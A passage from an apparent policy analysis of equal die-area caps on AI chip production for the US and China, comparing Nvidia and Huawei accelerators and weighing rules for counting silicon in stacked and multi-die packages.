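For now such a deal is hypothetical. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

### Ten million square millimetres

SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors in a square millimetre, and TSMC's N3P fits about 224 million. The Chinese allowance would therefore hold up to 1.1 quadrillion transistors and the American one up to 2.2 quadrillion, twice as many.

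Dividing the allowance by each chip's logic area and multiplying by its TPP shows a much wider gap:

- Ascend 950: 10,000,000 ÷ 800 = 12,500 chips × 8,000 TPP = 100 million TPP
- Rubin: 10,000,000 ÷ 1,700 = about 5,900 chips × 140,000 TPP = 824 million TPP

The table adds Nvidia's B300 and the chips' combined memory bandwidth. It counts Nvidia's chips as American, although TSMC makes their dies mostly in Taiwan. For the Ascend 950, it uses the 950DT, the version with fast memory.

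| Chip | Chips | Transistors (quadrillions, at most) | H100-equivalents | Memory bandwidth (thousand TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 12,500 | 1.1 | 6,300 | 50 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5,900 | 1.4 | 13,400 | 47 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 5,900 | 2.2 | 52,000 | 129 |

Rubin leads the Ascend in TPP by a factor of 8.2. Transistor density explains a factor of 2.0, and the other factor of 4.2 comes from design, clock speed and power, which depend only partly on the node. So denser nodes do give more compute, but the node is probably the smaller part of the American advantage. If Nvidia still made only B300s, its lead under the cap would be a factor of 2.1.

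### The 2026 baseline

A cap of 10 million mm² would be extremely tight. Epoch AI breaks its median estimate of Huawei's 2026 production down by memory supply, and the die areas then give the silicon:

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | Logic area (million mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably not HBM | 600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | Chinese HBM (240,000 units), smuggled HBM (80,000) | 256 |
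| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and previously smuggled HBM | 572 |

Huawei's total is about 1.43 billion mm². Nvidia's 5.9 million accelerators contain at most about 10 billion mm², if each has two dies of nearly the maximum size. Ten million mm² is therefore less than three days of Huawei's production and about nine hours of Nvidia's.

Under a cap that tight, the chips already in data centres would matter far more than new ones. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, puts roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States. It also cites estimates that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about two million H200s at the end of 2025. The cap would allow 52,000 H100-equivalents a year, which would add less than 3 percent to OpenAI's compute. A near-total halt would favour the United States mainly because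 it would preserve this lead in installed compute.

A cap near Huawei's current output has a different effect. In 2026 Nvidia makes about 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei 0.88 million, a ratio of 26. Nvidia has about seven times the logic area and gets about 3.7 times as much TPP from each square millimetre. An equal cap removes the factor of seven and leaves the other one:

| Scenario | Nvidia (million H100-equivalents) | Huawei (million H100-equivalents) | Ratio |
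|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 23 | 0.88 | 26 |
| Equal cap of 1.43 billion mm², 2026 products | 3.3 | 0.88 | 3.7 |
| Equal cap of 1.43 billion mm², only Rubin and Ascend 950 | 7.4 | 0.90 | 8.2 |

The last row is more realistic, because Nvidia would have a strong incentive to stop making older chips. It would still lose two thirds of its output, while Huawei would lose nothing. The cap would cut the American lead over China from a factor of 26 to a factor of 8, so the United States would stay ahead but China would gain relative to the status quo.

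The estimates behind these ratios are rough. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output is 6 percent of Nvidia's instead of just under 4 percent. IFP estimates that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would produce 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China in 2026, depending on whether Blackwell chips are compared at 8 or 4 bits. Other companies also make AI chips, including Chinese firms such as Cambricon and Google, whose TPUs added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Neither the uncertainty nor the other producers would bring the starting ratio close to 8.

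The level of the cap also determines whether the United States gives anything up. Nvidia could make 23 million H100-equivalents from 4.4 billion mm² if it made only Rubins, so a cap of 5 billion mm², half of its current area, would permit slightly more compute than it makes in 2026. But Nvidia would give up future growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

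#### Why the leader might resist a smaller lead

American negotiators would probably judge a cap by how much they give up, and Chinese negotiators by how much inequality remains. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the incentives to sign may be sensitive to the gap between the leading state and the next one, and assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

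A smaller lead may also make an agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leader and a follower who is six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, which gives the leader time to detect the breach and respond. A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the pause can fail if monitoring costs either state more than it gains from cooperating.

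An equal-area cap would move China only part of the way towards equal compute, so it would shorten the response time by less than this. Gan's figures also come from an illustrative scenario in which compute doubles every six months during the pause. That growth alone shortens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to under 6 within two years. A cap on chip production would slow that growth, giving both states more time even as it narrowed the gap between them.

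#### Imported chips

The calculations so far assume that each state uses only the chips its own firms design. IFP estimates that the January 2026 export rule could permit sales of up to one million H200s to China, which would provide about four times the compute that China could make domestically this year. An H200 has the same die area as an H100, so a million of them contain 814 million mm² of logic.

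If the cap covers only production, China could import American chips such as the H200 without using any of its allowance. If it covers what each state acquires, a Chinese buyer would get about 19 TPP per permitted square millimetre from an H200 and about 10 from an Ascend 950. The cap would then give China a reason to replace its own chips with American ones, which conflicts with Beijing's efforts to become self-sufficient.

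### How long the gap lasts

Epoch AI's forecast of a twofold density gap through 2030 is based on both foundries' roadmaps. TSMC plans to start production on its 1.6nm-class A16 process by 2028 and on the 1.4nm-class A14 by 2029, while SMIC moves to N+4 and then N+5.

An equal-area cap would probably widen the gap in practice, because it would end the shortage that keeps part of Nvidia's production on older nodes. In 2026, demand for TSMC's 3nm wafers is about three times the available capacity. Under a cap of 1.43 billion mm², Nvidia would need only 2,700 wafers a month for Rubin at 85 percent yield, or 4,700 at 50 percent. IFP reports that TSMC expects to reach 140,000 to 200,000 3nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC could also convert more lines to 3nm, since its advanced nodes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools.

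Huawei has no comparable reserve of denser capacity. It plans to raise performance fourfold from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but the move to N+4 should increase density by only about 20 percent. Epoch AI concludes that most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A chip with 3.3 times the silicon uses 3.3 times as much of an area cap, so unless Huawei also improves its designs, a fourfold gain per chip would be only about a 1.2-fold gain per permitted square millimetre.

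TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes a similar strategy for China as a whole, in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and designers rely on advanced packaging. An area cap would stop China from using more silicon to make up for older nodes, but TSMC's customers could still move to better ones.

Nvidia's chip after Rubin, Feynman, will reportedly stack two layers of logic on A16 in 2028. That would give it nearly four times the density of SMIC's N+4, measured by the chip's footprint. But good die area counts both layers, so the advantage per permitted square millimetre would stay about twofold. Huawei plans to stack logic in its accelerators from 2030, but it too would gain little from stacking under this rule.

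### Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth

Comparing the two states by TPP assumes that they want arithmetic speed. To answer a request, an AI model first processes the prompt, which requires mostly arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires constant reading from memory. Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this second stage.

An equal-area cap gives very different results when measured by bandwidth. For 10 million mm², the Ascend 950DT delivers slightly more than the B300, and Rubin's lead falls from 8.2 times to 2.6 times. Memory stacks sit beside the logic die and don't count toward the cap, so SMIC's older node is less of a handicap. The 950PR, which uses slower memory, would provide only 20,000 TB/s, less than half the B300's total.

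Real performance can also fall short of TPP. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, while its peak speed would suggest about 81 percent. A cap that gave both sides equal TPP would therefore still leave Huawei's customers behind on some tasks, at least until Huawei's software improves.

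### When memory is the scarcer input

A producer's output depends on whichever input runs out first:

accelerators = the smallest of (logic area ÷ area per chip), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and packaging capacity

IFP applies this reasoning to American chips, for which logic wafers, HBM and packaging were all sold out in 2026. In China, HBM has been much scarcer than logic. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. They thought Huawei could produce over 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies that Chinese fabs could make.

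In silicon area, that is about 0.4 billion to 6.7 billion mm². If Huawei depended entirely on Chinese HBM, any cap in this range would leave its output unchanged, even though the cap might look like a large concession.

Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage. Half of its expected 2026 units are 950PRs, which use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity. The rest need HBM from Huawei's foreign stockpile, which Epoch AI expects it to use up in 2026, or from Chinese makers, which should provide only enough for 240,000 of the 950DTs. Even that estimate may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume.

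#### What a logic cap does in the meantime

Suppose negotiators set the cap at Huawei's 2026 level of 1.43 billion mm². Without the memory stockpile, and with no growth in its other memory supplies, Huawei could use only about 0.86 billion mm² in 2027, so the cap would restrict Nvidia but not Huawei.

Huawei could still make dies up to the limit and store them. The spare 0.57 billion mm² would be enough for about 715,000 Ascend 950s, which Huawei could finish once it had more HBM. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its HBM wafer allocation from 30,000 a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. An annual logic cap that exceeds the memory supply would therefore let Huawei stockpile dies, which could later lead to a sudden increase in finished chips.

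The cap would begin to limit Huawei in about 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone could then support around 1 million H100-equivalents a year, which would need 1.6 billion mm² of logic at the Ascend 950's compute per square millimetre. Its optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Even with N+4's higher density, the cap would permit only about 1.1 million, less than a tenth of the low end. A Chinese government that expected its memory industry to grow this quickly would expect an equal cap to restrict China's compute little at first and severely later.

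#### What Nvidia would do with spare memory

Nvidia would have the opposite problem. If its logic fell to a seventh of the 2026 level, it would have access to far more HBM than the same designs needed. It could put more memory beside each square millimetre of logic, but only up to a limit, because the connections to memory run along a die's edges and a larger die has less edge relative to its area. Nvidia could respond with smaller dies, each with more HBM around it. TPP would not change, but the chips would run closer to their peak speed.

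Which input is scarce also affects which chips are worth making. IFP compares the H200, which has six HBM stacks, with the newer B200, which has eight of the same type. When HBM is the limit, the memory in one H200 could instead supply 0.75 of a B200, which would provide 1.7 times as much compute. Under a logic cap, the B200 would have little advantage, because it delivers only about 9 percent more 8-bit TPP per square millimetre than the H200.

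Negotiators could cap HBM instead of logic, or cap both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests monitoring HBM production along with logic dies and the later production steps. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products get 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and will get 9 times as much in 2028. An equal HBM cap would leave the United States ahead by about those factors, which are close to the 3.7 and 8.2 under an equal logic cap. It would bind Huawei immediately but would not cover the 950PR.

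### Correcting the cap

Negotiators who wanted to compensate for the difference between nodes could change the quotas or how they count area. The table shows how much more compute the American side would get than the Chinese side. The Chinese side makes Ascend 950s in every case.

| Rule | US lead with Rubin | US lead with B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal area | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Quotas in proportion to 2026 logic area | 58 | 15 |
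| Weights by transistor density | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| Weights by measured TPP per mm² | 1.0 | 1.0 |

#### Unequal area quotas

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes national or regional production quotas for high-performance AI chips, with chip makers logging every batch of wafers. The quotas could be unequal. If Nvidia made only Rubins, China would need 8.2 times the American area to match American TPP, and the United States would need 3.2 times the Chinese area to keep today's 26-to-1 lead in TPP.

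A compromise quota based on each side's recent production would not preserve the status quo. Nvidia has about seven times Huawei's logic area in 2026, but many of its chips are from the older Blackwell generation. If it kept seven times the area and switched entirely to Rubin, its compute lead would grow from 26 times to 58 times. American negotiators would want past area as the baseline, while Chinese negotiators would ask for past compute or parity.

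A quota for parity would also let China build many more fabs. If the United States had 1.43 billion mm², China would get 11.8 billion. With 400 mm² dies and 0.2 defects per cm², China would need 34,000 to 38,000 wafers a month to produce that area, about half of the 60,000 to 80,000 that Patel and colleagues project for SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 and 2027. The dies would be enough for almost 15 million Ascend 950s, far more than China could supply with memory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a country could build up a chip supply chain as a member, then withdraw and keep producing chips for years.

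Unequal quotas leave the incentive to adopt denser nodes untouched. Every additional transistor per square millimetre is still free, on both sides.

#### Weights by transistor density

If SMIC's N+3 is the reference, a node's weight is its transistor density divided by 113.4 MTr/mm². N3P has a weight of 1.98, so an allowance of 10 million weighted mm² permits 5.1 million mm² of Rubin dies. Both sides get the same number of potential transistors, but Rubin's lead in TPP falls only from 8.2 times to 4.2 times.

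The parties would argue about which density to use. The figures for N+3 and N3P describe only the densest logic cells. For a chip with TSMC's standard mix of logic, memory and analogue circuits, the fair weight for a 3nm process would be closer to 1.5. The United States could plausibly demand that weight and China a weight of 2. The lower weight would permit about a third more American area.

This rule removes much of the incentive to move to denser nodes. If SMIC moved from N+3 to N+4, each square millimetre would hold about 20 percent more transistors and use about 20 percent more of the allowance. SMIC would still gain if the new transistors were faster or used less power, but it would have to weigh that gain against more expensive wafers.

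Designers would have a new incentive to split their chips between nodes. An SRAM cell is the same size on N5 and N3E, but N5's weight is 1.21 and N3E's is 1.90. Moving a large cache from N3E to a separate N5 die would cut the allowance it uses by 36 percent. Designers could use the freed allowance for arithmetic units on the denser node.

#### Weights by measured compute

Weights based on TPP per square millimetre would close the gap in arithmetic speed. Relative to the Ascend 950's 10 TPP per mm², Rubin has a weight of 8.2, so 10 million weighted mm² permit about 714 Rubins or 12,500 Ascend 950s, each with a combined TPP of 100 million. But if every chip gets its own weight, the area cancels out:

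weighted area = area × (TPP ÷ area) ÷ 10 = TPP ÷ 10

The result is a TPP cap in different units. Inspectors would have to know each chip's TPP, which producers can misstate, and that was the main reason for counting silicon instead.

A single weight for each node would keep the focus on area, but someone would have to choose a chip to represent the node. A common weight for TSMC's 7nm-class processes would have been badly wrong for at least one of the original Ascend 910 and Nvidia's A100, whose performance per unit of area differs almost twofold. Producers could also lower a weight by submitting a slow version of a chip for measurement. A weight based on the 28-core Ascend 950 would be about 20 percent too low for the 36-core version.

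American negotiators could object that equal TPP is unfair in another respect, because the 714 Rubins would have a combined memory bandwidth of about 16,000 TB/s, while 12,500 Ascend 950DTs would have 50,000 TB/s.

Moving to a denser node brings no extra compute under the cap as long as that node's weight is accurate, but a better design on the same node does bring extra compute until someone measures the improvement.

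#### Weights on a schedule

Out-of-date weights help whichever side improves faster. Nvidia's TPP per square millimetre rose roughly 43 percent a year, from 19.4 for the H100 in 2022 to about 82 for Rubin in 2026. If the parties updated compute weights every two years and progress were smooth, Nvidia would produce about twice the intended compute just before each update.

Progress is not smooth, however. If the weight were based on the B300 and set a month before Rubin's release, Nvidia would get nearly four times the intended compute until the next update. The same delay would hardly have helped Huawei when it moved from the 910C to the 950. Producers could also time their releases to follow an update.

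Density weights suit a schedule better. TSMC announces its nodes years in advance, and IFP reports that customers typically begin working with it on advanced capacity two to three years before production. The parties could therefore agree on a weight for A16 before the first wafer starts. For an undisclosed SMIC process, they could apply a deliberately high provisional weight until SMIC provides samples for measurement. This would give SMIC a reason to disclose its new nodes early. China might object that the provisional weight penalises it for secrecy that protects its fabs from export controls.

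## Counting silicon in packages with several dies

Nvidia's B300 contains at least 106 dies. Two of them do the computing, and most of the others are memory. Anyone drafting a cap on die area therefore has to specify which dies count. The B300's total is 1,700 mm² if only the compute dies count and about 14,300 mm² if all the dies do.

### The parts of a Blackwell, a Rubin and an Ascend 950

The B300 has eight HBM stacks beside its two logic dies. In its predecessor, the B200, TechInsights (2025) found that each stack has eight memory dies on top of a base die, a controller that passes data between the memory dies and the processor. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* reports 12 memory dies per stack in the B300, which makes 96 memory dies and 8 base dies in the package.

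Epoch AI assumes that a stack has a standard footprint of 11 by 11 mm, or 121 mm². A die cannot be larger than its stack, so the base dies cover at most 968 mm² and the memory dies at most 11,616 mm². The true areas are probably somewhat smaller. SemiAnalysis gives SK hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, at which a 16-gigabit die would measure 100 mm². With either die area, the memory stacks account for nearly 90 percent of the silicon, which agrees with the figure that the newsletter Fireside Alpha gives for GPU packages in general.

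This total leaves out the interposer. Nvidia's earlier accelerators had one large silicon interposer under all the dies, but Blackwell uses small silicon bridges only where dies need dense connections, according to TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025). The bridges cover a fraction of the package. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* gives an analyst's figures of 3.3 times the reticle limit for Blackwell's package and 4 times for Rubin's, or about 2,830 and 3,430 mm². A full silicon interposer of either size would have more area than the two compute dies above it.

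Rubin adds separate dies for input and output (I/O) to this layout. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes two of them, one that connects the GPU to the system's main processor and a larger one that connects it to other GPUs. According to TweakTown, TSMC makes the I/O silicon on N5B, an older process than the N3P of the compute dies. If Rubin's memory stacks have the same footprint as the B300's, the package has about 760 mm² left (3,430 − 1,700 − 968). The gaps between dies take up some of that space, so the I/O dies must total less than that.

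Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that the Ascend 950 has separate I/O dies, but gives no size for them. Huawei may have made these dies on an older process, as it did for the original Ascend 910. The 950DT has four HBM stacks. In its 144 GB version, each stack probably has 12 memory dies.

| Silicon (mm²) | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | about 1,700 (4nm-class) | about 1,700 (N3P) | about 800 (N+3) |
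| I/O dies | none | under 760 (reportedly N5B) | size unknown |
| HBM base dies | up to 970 (DRAM process) | up to 970 (12nm or 4nm logic) | up to 480 |
| HBM memory dies | up to 11,600 | up to 11,600 | up to 5,800 |
| Total without interposer or bridges | 14,300 | 14,300–15,000 | 7,100 plus I/O dies |

Counting all the silicon in a package instead of only the compute dies has little effect on the comparison between Nvidia and Huawei. Rubin delivers 8.2 times as much TPP per square millimetre of compute die as the Ascend 950. Per square millimetre of all silicon, excluding Huawei's I/O dies, it delivers 8.2 to 8.7 times as much, but only about 6 times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which probably has only eight memory dies per stack. The choice of which dies to count matters more for how designers would respond to a cap.

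### Four counting rules

Negotiators could choose among four rules:

- All silicon counts the area of every die, including memory and any silicon interposer.
- Logic only leaves out the memory stacks and the interposer.
- A node threshold counts only dies from processes above a set transistor density.
- Package footprint counts the area that the silicon covers when seen from above, so a stack of dies counts once.

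A threshold of 110 MTr/mm² would cover all compute dies in the table below.

| Rule (mm²) | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All silicon | 14,300 | 14,300–15,000 | 7,100 plus I/O dies |
| Logic only | 1,700 | 1,700–2,460 | 800 plus I/O dies |
| Denser than 110 MTr/mm² | 1,700 | 1,700–3,430 | 800 plus any dense I/O dies |
| Footprint | 2,670 | 2,670–3,430 | 1,280 plus I/O dies |

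#### All silicon

Counting all the silicon in a package avoids arguments about what each die does, but the total is mostly memory. The B200 and the B300 are about equally fast at 8 bits, yet the B300 has 37 percent more silicon because its memory stacks have 12 layers instead of 8. Under a cap on total silicon, Nvidia could make 37 percent more B200s than B300s.

The designer wouldn't necessarily lose memory bandwidth. Epoch AI notes that Huawei lists both the 96 GB and 144 GB versions of the 950DT at 4 TB/s. Taller stacks add capacity, which determines how large a model fits on the chip. A cap would strengthen an existing tendency to cut memory. Reports suggest that Nvidia may reduce the memory of its planned Rubin Ultra from 1 TB to as little as 192 GB to cope with the HBM shortage.

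Splitting a die or stacking dies does not reduce the count under this rule. The rule slightly discourages splitting, because the extra circuits each piece needs to communicate with the others add to the count.

#### Logic only

A logic-only rule matches the AI logic that earlier calculations used, but it depends on a clear boundary between logic and memory. HBM base dies are eroding that boundary. Up to HBM3E, the generation in the B300, memory makers produced base dies on their own DRAM lines, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce. HBM4 doubles the number of data connections, and Tom's Hardware calls it close to impossible to route them properly on a DRAM process. SK hynix reportedly has TSMC make the base dies for Nvidia's HBM4 on a 12nm process, while Samsung uses its own 4nm process. (Micron reportedly stays with DRAM processes for HBM4, but Chu and colleagues believe that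 it is effectively out of the running for Rubin.)

Better processes leave room for other circuits in the base die. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies Next-Gen HBM4 Base Dies, Built on 12nm and 5nm Nodes* reports that the logic in a base die takes only 39 percent as much area on N5 as on TSMC's 12nm process. Across eight stacks, the switch could free up to 590 mm², although the connections to the memory and the processor probably shrink much less than the logic. Samsung wants to use such space for circuits that are now on the processor. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung mainly wants to move the memory controller, because this "reclaims valuable XPU silicon" (XPU is a general term for accelerators). Fireside Alpha describes moving compute into the base die as the next step. TrendForce expects SK hynix to use TSMC's 3nm process for the base dies of HBM4E and Samsung to use 2nm for HBM5.

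A cap that exempts memory stacks would make it more attractive for Nvidia to move arithmetic units into the stacks' base dies, where they would not count toward the cap. A Rubin-sized package has up to 968 mm² of base dies, equal to 57 percent of the area of its compute silicon.

The exemption for interposers has a similar weakness. Ahmad and Wagner write that AMD's MI350X accelerator has "active interposer dies" under its compute dies. These interposers contain the cache, the I/O circuits and the network that connects the parts of the chip, whereas a passive interposer contains only wires. If the rule exempted interposers by name, AMD could leave much of its logic out of the count.

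The rule would also have to cover or exempt the general-purpose processors in each rack. Chu and colleagues describe the compute die of Vera, the processor that Nvidia pairs with Rubin, as a maximum-size 3nm die. The 72 Rubins in a rack contain about 122,000 mm² of compute silicon and the 36 Veras about 31,000 mm², so including the Veras would raise the rack's total by a quarter. If the cap exempted general-purpose processors, a designer could add arithmetic units to them.

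#### A node threshold

US export rules apply such a threshold by counting only dies with non-planar transistors. A higher threshold would keep cheap, older silicon from using up the allowance, but it would also make the count depend on details that don't affect speed. Samsung's 4nm process has about the same density as TSMC's N5 and would exceed 110 MTr/mm², while SK hynix's 12nm base dies would fall far short. Two equally fast Rubins could therefore differ by up to 968 mm² in counted area if their memory came from different suppliers.

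The density threshold would be hard to set. A threshold of 110 MTr/mm² would cover the Ascend 950 but not dies made on TSMC's N6 or SMIC's N+2. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 910C accounts for 40 percent of Huawei's logic area in 2026, and any 910C dies made on N+2 would not count. A threshold of 130 MTr/mm², where the 5nm generation starts, would exempt Huawei entirely until it adopted N+4.

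Any threshold gives designers a reason to split their chips and move as much as possible to a process just below it. Nvidia split Rubin even without a cap, to free space for computing, as SemiAnalysis explains. Chu and colleagues attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over the B200 to 40 percent more cores, arithmetic units twice as wide and a 25 percent faster clock. The denser process and the freed space both helped make room for the additional units.

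The split also makes transistor densities ambiguous. Nvidia attributes 336 billion transistors to the Rubin GPU. If they are all on the compute dies, the average density is 198 MTr/mm². If the count also includes 760 mm² of I/O dies, the average is 137 MTr/mm².

#### Package footprint

Footprint is the easiest quantity to measure, because an inspector does not have to identify the process or separate the dies. But it omits silicon underneath other silicon, which already excludes most of the silicon in HBM stacks. The B300's stacks contain 12,600 mm² of silicon but add less than 1,000 mm² to its footprint.

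Nvidia's longer-term plans include stacking memory directly on top of the logic, according to Epoch AI. That would shrink Rubin's footprint by up to 968 mm², more than a quarter, without reducing the amount of silicon. A cap on footprint would therefore give designers a reason to stack as much silicon as they could cool.

### Cache on an older process

AMD stacks dies made on different processes. The planned MI450X has a compute die on TSMC's 2nm process, N2, above a base die on N3P. If AMD divides the work as it did in the MI350X, the base die will hold the functions that benefit least from a denser process.

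An example with invented areas shows how each rule would treat such a design. A flat accelerator has 1,600 mm² of silicon on N3E, with 900 mm² for arithmetic and 700 mm² for cache. A designer then moves the cache to a base die on N6. A memory cell takes 0.021 µm² on N3E and 0.027 µm² on N6, so the cache grows to 900 mm² and the arithmetic dies fit exactly on top of it.

| Rule (mm², without HBM) | Flat design | Cache underneath |
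|---|---|---|
| All silicon | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Logic only | 1,600 | 1,800, or 900 if the base die passes as an interposer |
| Denser than 110 MTr/mm² | 1,600 | 900 |
| Footprint | 1,600 | 900 |

Both versions have the same arithmetic units and roughly the same peak speed. The stacked design counts as larger under the all-silicon and strict logic-only rules, because the cache needs more area on the older process. It counts as 44 percent smaller under the node threshold and the footprint rule, so the designer could fit 78 percent more arithmetic units into the same allowance. Real designs would gain less, because the vertical connections between stacked dies take up space and the upper die is harder to cool.

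### LogicFolding and density per footprint

Huawei's LogicFolding splits a single block of logic between two stacked dies, bonded face to face. The manufacturer joins tiny copper pads on both dies directly, a technique called hybrid bonding. The pads are so close together that the joint acts like another layer of wiring. In a conventional chip, which has one layer of transistors, signals between distant parts travel along wires above that layer. In a folded chip, a signal can pass to the other die instead of crossing its own, which shortens the slowest paths and allows a faster clock. AMD's stacked chips instead put different functions on each layer.

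Huawei's roadmap for the technique starts with phone processors. It gives density as the number of transistors in all layers divided by the footprint. The density rises from 155 MTr/mm² in 2025 to 238 in 2026, 292 in 2030 and 400 in 2031. Huawei calls the 2031 figure equivalent to a 1.4nm process.

Ahmad and Wagner give lower figures for the same roadmap because they convert it to Bohr's formula. Their figures start at about 114 for N+3 and reach 215 in 2030 and 295 in 2031. Each is about 74 percent of Huawei's, so their 295 is evidently Huawei's 400 on a different scale.

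A simple formula shows how much of the increase comes from stacking:

footprint density = density of one layer × (1 + share of the footprint with a second layer)

On Huawei's scale, the 2026 chip's density of 238 is 1.54 times the 155 of a single layer, so the chip would need a second layer over about 54 percent of its footprint. The figure for 2030 implies 88 percent if the density of each layer does not change. Two complete layers at that density would reach at most 310. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei will spend the years after 2026 stacking more of the chip. If SMIC's N+4 made each layer 20 percent denser, the 2030 chip would need a second layer over only 57 percent of its footprint.

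The target for 2031 exceeds what two layers of N+3 can hold. Ahmad and Wagner think it implies either a third layer, some use of EUV machines, or much denser patterning without them. By their own projections, two full layers of N+5 would reach 327 on Bohr's scale, above the 295 that Huawei needs.

Ahmad and Wagner apply Huawei's method to the MI450X and get 460 MTr/mm² in 2026. If the base die contributes N3P's 224, the N2 die must contribute about 236. On this measure, AMD's chip is 56 percent denser than Huawei's target for 2031. The 460 is a theoretical figure that assumes dense logic cells everywhere, which is unrealistic for a base die with cache and I/O circuits.

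| Chip | Density per footprint (MTr/mm²) | Layers | Average density per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei N+3, unstacked | 113 | 1 | 113 |
| Huawei roadmap for 2031 | 295 | 2 | 148 |
| Huawei roadmap for 2031 | 295 | 3 | 98 |
| AMD MI450X | 460 | 2 | 230 |

The averages per layer are the relevant figures for a cap on good die area. A fully folded chip with a footprint of 400 mm² uses 800 mm² of processed silicon. A cap on footprint would count only half of that silicon, so Huawei could make twice as many transistors within the same allowance. With three layers, the cap would count only a third.

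### Counting every layer

Total active area closes this gap by adding up the area of every layer that contains logic transistors, wherever the layer sits in the package. It excludes passive interposers and DRAM dies but includes active interposers and base dies made on logic processes. The stacked design in the cache example would have a total active area of 1,800 mm², and Rubin would have between 2,670 and 3,430 mm².

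Under this rule, stacking no longer gives a producer extra transistors, but it can still make them faster. Huawei reports a 13 percent higher peak clock for its first folded phone chip at the same voltage, and in its roadmap the company aims to raise the clock of its fastest phone cores from 2.75 GHz to about 5 GHz by 2031. If accelerators gained as much, they would deliver more compute from the same active area. A cap on wafer starts would treat stacking the same way, because each layer comes from its own wafer.

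Weighting each die's area by the density of its node would make total active area fairer to designs that mix processes. With N+3 as the reference, the weight is 1.90 for N3E and 0.95 for N6. The flat design in the cache example then counts as 3,040 weighted mm² and the stacked design as 2,565, or 16 percent less, so moving cache to an older process still lowers the total.

Weights would also reduce the difference between Rubin's memory suppliers. AnandTech's area ratio implies that TSMC's 12nm process fits about 54 million transistors per square millimetre, which gives it a weight of 0.47. SK hynix's base dies would add at most 460 weighted mm² to each Rubin and Samsung's at most 1,180, compared with 3,360 for the compute dies. Nvidia would still have a reason to prefer SK hynix's HBM, at least until designers move accelerator circuits into the base dies.

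Wafer-to-wafer bonding complicates the count because it fuses two complete wafers before the dies are separated, so some good dies end up attached to bad ones. LogicFolding mainly depends on this method. Suppose each wafer has 100 phone-chip-sized dies and 70 of them work. The two wafers have 140 good dies, but if the defects are independent, only 49 stacks have two good layers. A cap applied at the die test would count 140 dies against the producer's allowance, although only 98 end up in working stacks. At the 12 percent yield that Epoch AI calculates for 800 mm² dies, about one stack in a hundred would work, and the producer would lose almost 90 percent of its allowance.

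Counting after bonding would remove this penalty. A producer could also avoid most of it by using die-to-wafer bonding, in which a machine places dies that have passed their tests one by one on the other wafer. If it places them only where the lower die also works, few good dies are wasted. A cap that counted at the die test would therefore push makers of large accelerators towards this method.

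## The reticle limit and wafer-scale processors

Designers put several dies in one package partly because lithography machines cannot print a single die larger than 858 mm². The American company Cerebras avoids this limit by not cutting the wafer into dies. Its processor is one piece of silicon with an area of about 46,000 mm², equal to about 57 H100 dies.

### Where the 858 mm² come from

The mask, or reticle, for each layer of a chip is six inches square. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?*, the lithography machine's optics shrink the mask's pattern fourfold in each direction. One exposure can cover at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm², on both SMIC's deep ultraviolet machines and TSMC's standard EUV machines.

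Nvidia's A100 fills 96 percent of the reticle field and the H100 fills 95 percent. Designers accept the lower yields of such large dies because moving data within a piece of silicon takes much less energy than moving it between pieces. According to SIGOPS's *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, data transfer within a wafer is typically 10 to 100 times more energy-efficient than transfer across a circuit board.

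### Half the field on high-NA machines

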